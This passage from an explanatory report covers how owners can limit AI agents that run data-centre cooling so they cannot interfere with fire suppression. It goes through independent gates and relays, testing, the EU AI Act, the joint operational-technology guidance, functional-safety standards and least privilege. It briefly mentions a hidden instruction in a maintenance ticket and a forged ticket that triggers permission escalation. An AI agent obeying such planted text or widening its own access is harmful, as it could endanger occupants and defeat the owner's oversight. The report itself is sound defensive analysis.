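Rules can also be correct but too narrow. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), existing filters for vehicles focus on immediate dangers such as collisions, rather than whether a command leaves the vehicle able to complete its journey. Similarly, a data centre might keep a tank of chilled water for power cuts. A filter that checked only the room's temperature would let the agent use up the water before a power cut, because no command would overheat the room at the time.

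These problems are a reason to give the layers different sources of information, so that one faulty sensor can't defeat them all. They don't justify relying on the agent's own judgment instead, since the agent may have the same outdated data and can also be talked out of a rule.

#### What testing can show

A deterministic gate is far easier to test than a language model. Suppose its inputs are which of four fans a request concerns, the fan's current and requested speeds in whole percentages, and whether there is an alarm, other airflow and a recent reading. These inputs have 326,432 possible combinations, and a computer can test them all within minutes. The test can prove that the gate follows its rules in every combination, but not that the rules are right or that the inputs are accurate.

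Physical parts need repeated trials. To be 95% confident that a relay fails less than once in 100 operations, engineers need about 300 operations in a row without a failure. Even then, the result applies only to the conditions tested. Two approval bodies had missed the Idaho fire panel's defect, which appeared during power cuts. Tests of the data centre's gate should therefore include power cuts, frozen sensors, swapped labels and restarts halfway through a command.

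There is less evidence about complete systems in which an AI agent can act. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. It finds comparatively strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose problems, but much less complete evidence for those that change settings or act by themselves. The evidence for buildings is probably no better.

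Owners can still test whether their limits depend on the agent behaving well. Engineers can isolate the gas and move the servers' work elsewhere, then replace the agent with a program that sends the worst commands it can find. They have to repeat the test whenever someone changes a fan, a label or the software, since any of these changes can create a new way around the limits.

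## What do laws, standards and official guidance require?

Limiting a cooling agent's permissions, and enforcing those limits outside the agent, is good engineering practice. Whether an owner must do this depends mainly on where the building is and what the AI is for. The European Union's AI Act is binding law and explicitly mentions fire protection. Most of the other documents are advice, or become binding only when a contract or another rule refers to them.

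### Fire alarms in the EU AI Act

The Act reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A recital explains the law but isn't itself a rule. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* gives as examples systems that monitor water pressure and "fire alarm controlling systems in cloud computing centres".

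The recital also describes a safety component of infrastructure as something that directly protects the infrastructure, or people and property, but isn't needed for the infrastructure to function. A fire alarm fits because servers can run without one. Components used only for cybersecurity don't count.

The Act covers a fire alarm in a cloud centre only if the alarm is an AI system, meaning one that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add that not every automated decision-making system meets this definition. A release panel with fixed voting logic probably doesn't, so the Act probably would not have applied to the panel in Idaho.

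The law firm McCann FitzGerald explains in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) that, under the draft guidelines, a system belongs to this high-risk class only if its user is a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same AI fire controller could be high-risk in one company's data centre but not belong to this class in another's, even though the gas is equally dangerous in both. A designated operator doesn't have to tell suppliers its status and can instead demand high-risk compliance when it buys.

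AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that falls under a product law in Annex I and needs a third-party assessment. This seems to add little for fire panels, because Europe regulates them as construction products and the law on those isn't in Annex I. Annex I does include machinery, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to move machinery to a separate part of the list. The Commission will instead write the AI requirements for machines into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

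### What an AI is for and what it can reach

Classification under the Act depends heavily on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider describes in instructions, sales material and technical documents. Intended purpose is closer to a system's scope than to its authority. If a company sells an AI agent that manages cooling to save energy, that purpose doesn't make the agent a safety component, even if an installer has left it able to write to the fire panel.

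The Act's definition of a safety component partly closes this gap, because it also includes anything whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that this can cover systems that at first seem unrelated to safety. Lawmakers thought the old wording risked making too many systems high-risk, so they tried to narrow the class in the Omnibus. It keeps this part of the definition but excludes AI used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

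A cooling agent that can blow extinguishing gas out of an occupied building's server room during a fire arguably meets that last condition. An agent that could only overheat the servers probably doesn't, because the condition mentions health and safety but not property. Even the first case is uncertain, because Annex III covers AI "intended to be used" as a safety component, and nobody intended the cooling agent for that. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

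Providers of general-purpose agents rarely describe a single purpose. The European Commission would count high-risk uses as intended if a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them.

The owner can also legally become the provider by changing a system's intended purpose. For example, a data-centre company that gives an ordinary office agent the job of managing fire alarms may take on a provider's duties. Under the Omnibus, the original provider then has to hand over documentation, information on known failure modes and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

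If a company leaves the same agent connected to the fire panel by mistake, it hasn't obviously changed the agent's purpose, but the agent can do the same damage. An owner therefore can't rely on the legal classification instead of checking what the agent can reach.

### Acting and advising in the Commission's examples

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of its AI Act help desk, sorts examples into high-risk and not.

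| AI system | High-risk? | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Controls fire alarms in a cloud centre | yes | direct safety function |
| Adjusts traffic lights to traffic | yes | directly affects road safety |
| Recognises heavy objects on weak bridges | yes | a missed object could mean an undetected collapse risk |
| Translates between a control centre and drivers | yes | contributes to the safety of public transport |
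| Patrols a heating plant as a robot | no | can detect problems but not intervene |
| Predicts gas-pipeline maintenance | no | separate safety systems keep working |
| Manages trouble tickets | no | only improves service |

In these examples, an AI that acts on equipment to protect people is high-risk, but one that only supplies information may or may not be. The bridge system and the patrol robot detect danger and leave the response to someone else, and the translation tool doesn't control anything.

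Some of the difference comes from whether another safeguard would still work. If the pipeline software misses a fault, the ordinary safety systems can still respond, but there may be no other check if a system misses a lorry on a weak bridge. This is a sensible test, but the Commission doesn't apply it clearly. It excludes a traffic-analysis system partly because traffic systems "can function without it", although the recital makes that same property part of what a safety component is. The two are consistent only if the Commission means that traffic systems can function *safely* without it.

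The electricity examples are harder to reconcile. AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions on critical functions, such as distributing load or shutting down. But it isn't high-risk if a human operator checks the anomalies, because then it only "exists to enrich the decision-making process". Supporting a decision is nearly the same as enriching it, and the high-risk version presumably has an operator too.

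Urgency only partly separates the excluded systems from the high-risk ones. It fits the Commission's exclusion of anomaly detection that serves as a basis for future improvements, at least for software that engineers consult once a month. But the Commission also excludes a system that warns the control centre of an impending outage so that operators can switch loads in time, and load distribution is one of the critical functions in the high-risk example.

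The Commission's reasoning about this warning system also has a gap. It observes that a wrong warning wouldn't cause an outage. That is true of a false alarm, but a missed warning is a failure on demand and could do harm if operators had come to rely on the system. The Commission answers that the warning is one precaution among several and not essential. Whether that remains true depends on how much the control centre relies on the warnings after a few years of accurate ones.

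For a fire camera in a designated cloud centre, the examples suggest the following:

- If the camera's alarm can release the gas, or the gas needs its vote, the camera is very likely high-risk.
- If it only alerts staff while conventional detectors work independently, the patrol robot is the closest comparison and the camera is probably not high-risk.
- If the owner removes some of those detectors because the camera performs well, the bridge becomes the better comparison, even though nobody has changed the camera.

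An AI that mutes detectors would probably be high-risk as well. McCann FitzGerald lists six safety functions from the draft, the last of which is controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function. Muting detectors closely matches this, though again the provider must have intended the AI to do it.

#### The exceptions

Under Article 6(3), a system on the Annex III list can still be exempt from the high-risk class if it doesn't materially influence decisions. The law firm ADVANT Nctm gives sorting documents and looking up rules as examples in *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Software that files inspection reports could qualify for this exemption.

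The European Commission states that none of the exceptions applies to a fire-alarm controller. McCann FitzGerald expects the exceptions to be of little use for infrastructure generally, because a system that directly protects something does more than a supporting task. Providers will therefore mostly argue about whether their AI is a safety component.

### Duties and dates

According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the Act's duties for high-risk systems are in Articles 8 to 27. Three of these articles are the most directly relevant to physical equipment.

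Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires a risk-management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider must consider foreseeable misuse as well as normal use, and test the system against measures and probability thresholds chosen in advance. The Act doesn't set these thresholds, but for a fire controller they should cover missed fires and false releases separately, because a single accuracy figure would hide the trade-off between them.

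Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output, and stop it with a button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. A safe stop is straightforward for a traffic-light controller that can fall back to a fixed cycle. Stopping a fire controller, however, leaves the room unprotected unless conventional detection takes over, so the provider has to design the safe state before the stop button can be useful.

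Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, and requires protection against outsiders who try to alter the system's behaviour. A hidden instruction in a maintenance ticket would be such an attempt. The article doesn't prescribe a gateway, a relay or any other means of enforcement.

For critical infrastructure, the Act lets providers assess their own compliance, so a fire controller may go on sale without an independent check that it meets these requirements. Authorities supervise the market. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though the limits are lower for smaller firms.

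These duties don't apply yet. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved their start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for Annex I products to 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says these dates are fixed regardless of when the supporting technical standards appear, so companies shouldn't plan on a further delay.

If a high-risk system is on the market before the duties begin, the Act applies to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Legal 500 reports that the test applies to each type and model. An AI fire controller that reaches the market in November 2027 might therefore stay outside the rules for its whole working life. It is less clear whether a model that retrains every night ever changes "significantly",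 since each night's change may be small.

The guidelines that contain these examples are also unfinished. The European Commission published a draft on 19 May 2026, and its help desk still called it a draft in September. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from the compliance-software company Secure Privacy, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The contradictory electricity examples clearly need fixing before then. The final version won't be binding, but a provider who departs from it will need good reasons.

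### The joint guidance on operational technology

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre, published joint guidance on AI in operational technology. It is advice for owners of critical infrastructure, not law, and it applies whether or not a system would be classified as high-risk in the EU.

The agencies' warning that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" is the clearest statement on the subject in any of these documents. The agencies give it to explain a reliability risk, not as a formal prohibition. It concerns decisions, so it doesn't rule out using a language model to summarise alarms for an operator. Using a model to filter the alarms first is a harder case, because the operator can't consider alarms that the model has removed.

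The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners tell owners to "limit" active control by AI without a human in the loop. They accept that some AI will control equipment directly, so this is not a requirement for human approval, although people sometimes summarise it that way. The agencies ask for caution with such systems because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to determine when a person steps in.

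The agencies also want every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should decide in advance how poor the AI's output has to be before this happens, and include AI failures in their existing safety procedures. In the data centre, this means keeping the old cooling controls working and tested, and keeping people who can use them, since the agencies warn that staff may lose their manual skills. They recommend training staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration sensor readings or their own senses.

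The agencies' most protective measure is to push data out of the equipment network without giving the AI a permanent way back in, but this also prevents the AI from running the cooling.

The agencies advise owners to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. When owners buy equipment, the agencies recommend that they ask suppliers to disclose any AI in their products and to report signs that it could give bad advice or take inappropriate action. They also recommend contracts that let the operator switch AI features off. This matters for safety equipment because an update could add an AI feature to a building platform that had none when the owner approved it.

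The later guidance on AI agents in general, which CISA (2026) and five of the other agencies released on 1 May, isn't law either.

### Why learned models fit functional-safety standards badly

IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard, starts from a specific hazard and a specific function meant to control it. The designer determines how reliable the function has to be and gives it a safety integrity level, or SIL. For functions that rarely have to act, the levels correspond to these probabilities of failure on demand:

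| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Test demands without a failure, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1–10% | about 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1–1% | about 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01–0.1% | about 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001–0.01% | about 30,000 |

The last column, which isn't part of the standard, gives the number of consecutive successes needed to show that the true rate is below the top of the range. That number is roughly 3 divided by the top of the range.

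Judged only by probability of failure, Kenexis' single industrial sensor, which fails on 3.3% of demands, would reach SIL 1, and its two-out-of-three arrangement would reach SIL 2. The hypothetical two-zone fire system described earlier, which missed 9.75% of fires, would barely reach SIL 1. These ratings are only a point of comparison, because fire panels have their own product standards.

A SIL describes how likely a safety function is to fail to act when needed. A gas system with a high SIL for putting out fires could still release gas on people far too often. Preventing that is a separate safety function ("no release while the room is occupied") and needs its own target. If an AI supplier advertises a single SIL, it covers only one of these two functions.

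To show that a system meets these figures, engineers normally calculate the failure rates of the hardware. They control mistakes in the software by specifying what it must do, tracing each requirement to the code, and reviewing and testing the result, rather than relying on testing alone. This works well for a rule such as "open the valve if two of three sensors exceed 48 bar", but badly for a neural network that recognises smoke, because nobody can write down every way smoke may look on camera, and no line of code corresponds to any one requirement.

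The remaining option is testing, and the table shows how much would be necessary. A camera would have to detect about 300 test fires in a row to support a SIL 2 claim, and the fires would have to resemble those in the actual room. Different lighting or a new row of racks could invalidate the result. Retraining the model could also invalidate it, because the tests apply to the old version.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults in safety software at SIL 2 and above. This gives developers little help in justifying a learned model, though it isn't a general ban on machine learning, which has changed enormously since the passage was written.

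ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, addresses the subject directly. It divides AI technology into three classes, according to whether existing safety standards can cover it, can cover it with additional methods, or can't cover it even then. It also distinguishes how close the AI is to the safety function:

- *Usage level A* covers AI inside the safety-related system, such as a camera whose vote releases gas.
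- *Level B* covers AI that engineers use to develop such a system.
- *Level C* covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly.
- *Level D* covers AI that can't affect the function, because the designer has separated the two sufficiently.

The cooling agent starts at level C because its fans can dilute the gas. If a relay from the fire panel cuts the fans' power regardless of what the agent commands, the agent loses that influence and moves towards level D. This is often the easiest way for an owner to handle a learned model, because engineers have to prove that the separation works rather than that the model is safe.

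TR 5469 is a technical report, which provides information but sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. ISO and IEC therefore began work on ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification meant to set requirements for AI in functional safety. In 2025, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners noted that international AI standards were still aimed mainly at ordinary computer systems, and that AI may not meet the safety certification required in operational technology.

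A learned detector might find smouldering cables earlier than any certified device, so the standards' preference for fixed logic could mean more fires. Certification also doesn't guarantee reliability, since the Idaho panel had a fault even though two approval bodies had tested its model. But engineers could trace that fault to a particular link on a circuit board. Tracing a missed fire to a particular part of a neural network, or showing that a repair had worked, would be much harder.

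#### Fire codes

Fire codes address the problem by regulating the equipment. NFPA 72, the US fire-alarm code, already covers cameras whose software recognises smoke. A testing organisation must have approved both the camera and the software for that use, the settings must be protected against unauthorised changes, and any change to the software requires new testing. On a plain reading, these rules apply to learned models as much as to older image analysis. A detector that retrained itself would need new testing each time, so in practice the installer has to freeze the model.

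The standards for gas systems work the same way. Where NFPA 12 requires a lockout valve or a pneumatic delay, the device stops or delays the gas whether a person, a faulty panel or an AI agent triggered the release.

### Least privilege in the Singapore Consensus

The second *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, July 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles for managing their risks. The first, least privilege, requires explicit authorisation for any increase in an agent's permissions.

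The report divides the work among several parties. The developer should tie the agent's permissions to the task and check each tool call before it runs. The deployer, here the data centre's owner, should adapt the limits to the site and decide which actions need fresh approval. Cloud companies should provide isolated environments for the agent to run in. This division is useful because a developer can't know which of a building's network addresses belongs to the fire panel.

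Bengio and colleagues found similar advice in Singapore, the United States and China, where the industry ministry told deployers not to let agents use administrator privileges. They describe least privilege as one of the clearest areas of agreement on AI agents, but "not yet an enforceable regulation", and call their findings exploratory.

The principle needs some adaptation for physical equipment. In the report, an agent's permissions change as its task evolves. Removing permissions this way is a good idea, for example when a fire alarm ends the agent's control of the fans. Adding them is riskier, because a forged ticket could make the software register a change of task and grant new permissions.

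The isolation methods in the report's examples mostly protect files and networks. They would keep an agent from breaking into a fire panel, but not from misusing a fan control that the owner has given it. Another of the ten principles is that people can interrupt an agent. This includes undoing consequential actions, which is possible for a deleted file with a backup but not for discharged gas. The principle also calls for override mechanisms independent of the agent, which suit buildings much better.

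The companion report covers only general-purpose agents, so it excludes specialised cooling controllers like those at the Trane sites, even though they may have more direct control over equipment than a language model does.

### How the documents compare

| Document | Who has to follow it | AI roles covered | Limits on specific actuators |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | providers and deployers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 for infrastructure | commanding and inhibiting for safety purposes, and some detecting and advising | none |
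| Commission's draft guidelines | nobody | the same, with examples | none, though they name fire-alarm controllers |
| Joint guidance of 2025 | nobody | all, with most caution about direct control | none |
| IEC 61508 | anyone bound to it by contract or another rule | any role inside a safety function | only those the designer specifies |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | nobody | AI inside a safety function or able to affect it | none |
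| Singapore Consensus | nobody | any role, if a general-purpose agent fills it | none |
| NFPA gas standards | owners and installers where local rules adopt them | not specific to AI | detailed rules for gas valves, alarms and delays |

The detailed limits on actuators come from the fire standards. They regulate the valve that releases the suppression gas much more closely than the fans, circuit breakers and detector settings around it, which are the controls an AI agent managing cooling is most likely to reach.

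An owner who wants a firm rule, such as one that no AI may mute a smoke detector, can put it in the contract with the supplier and the installer. The contract should describe the limit as something an inspector can test, for example that the fire panel ignores every write command from the agent's gateway. A promise that the agent "will not interfere with fire safety" would be much harder to check, and the supplier could honestly believe it while the panel still accepted the agent's commands.
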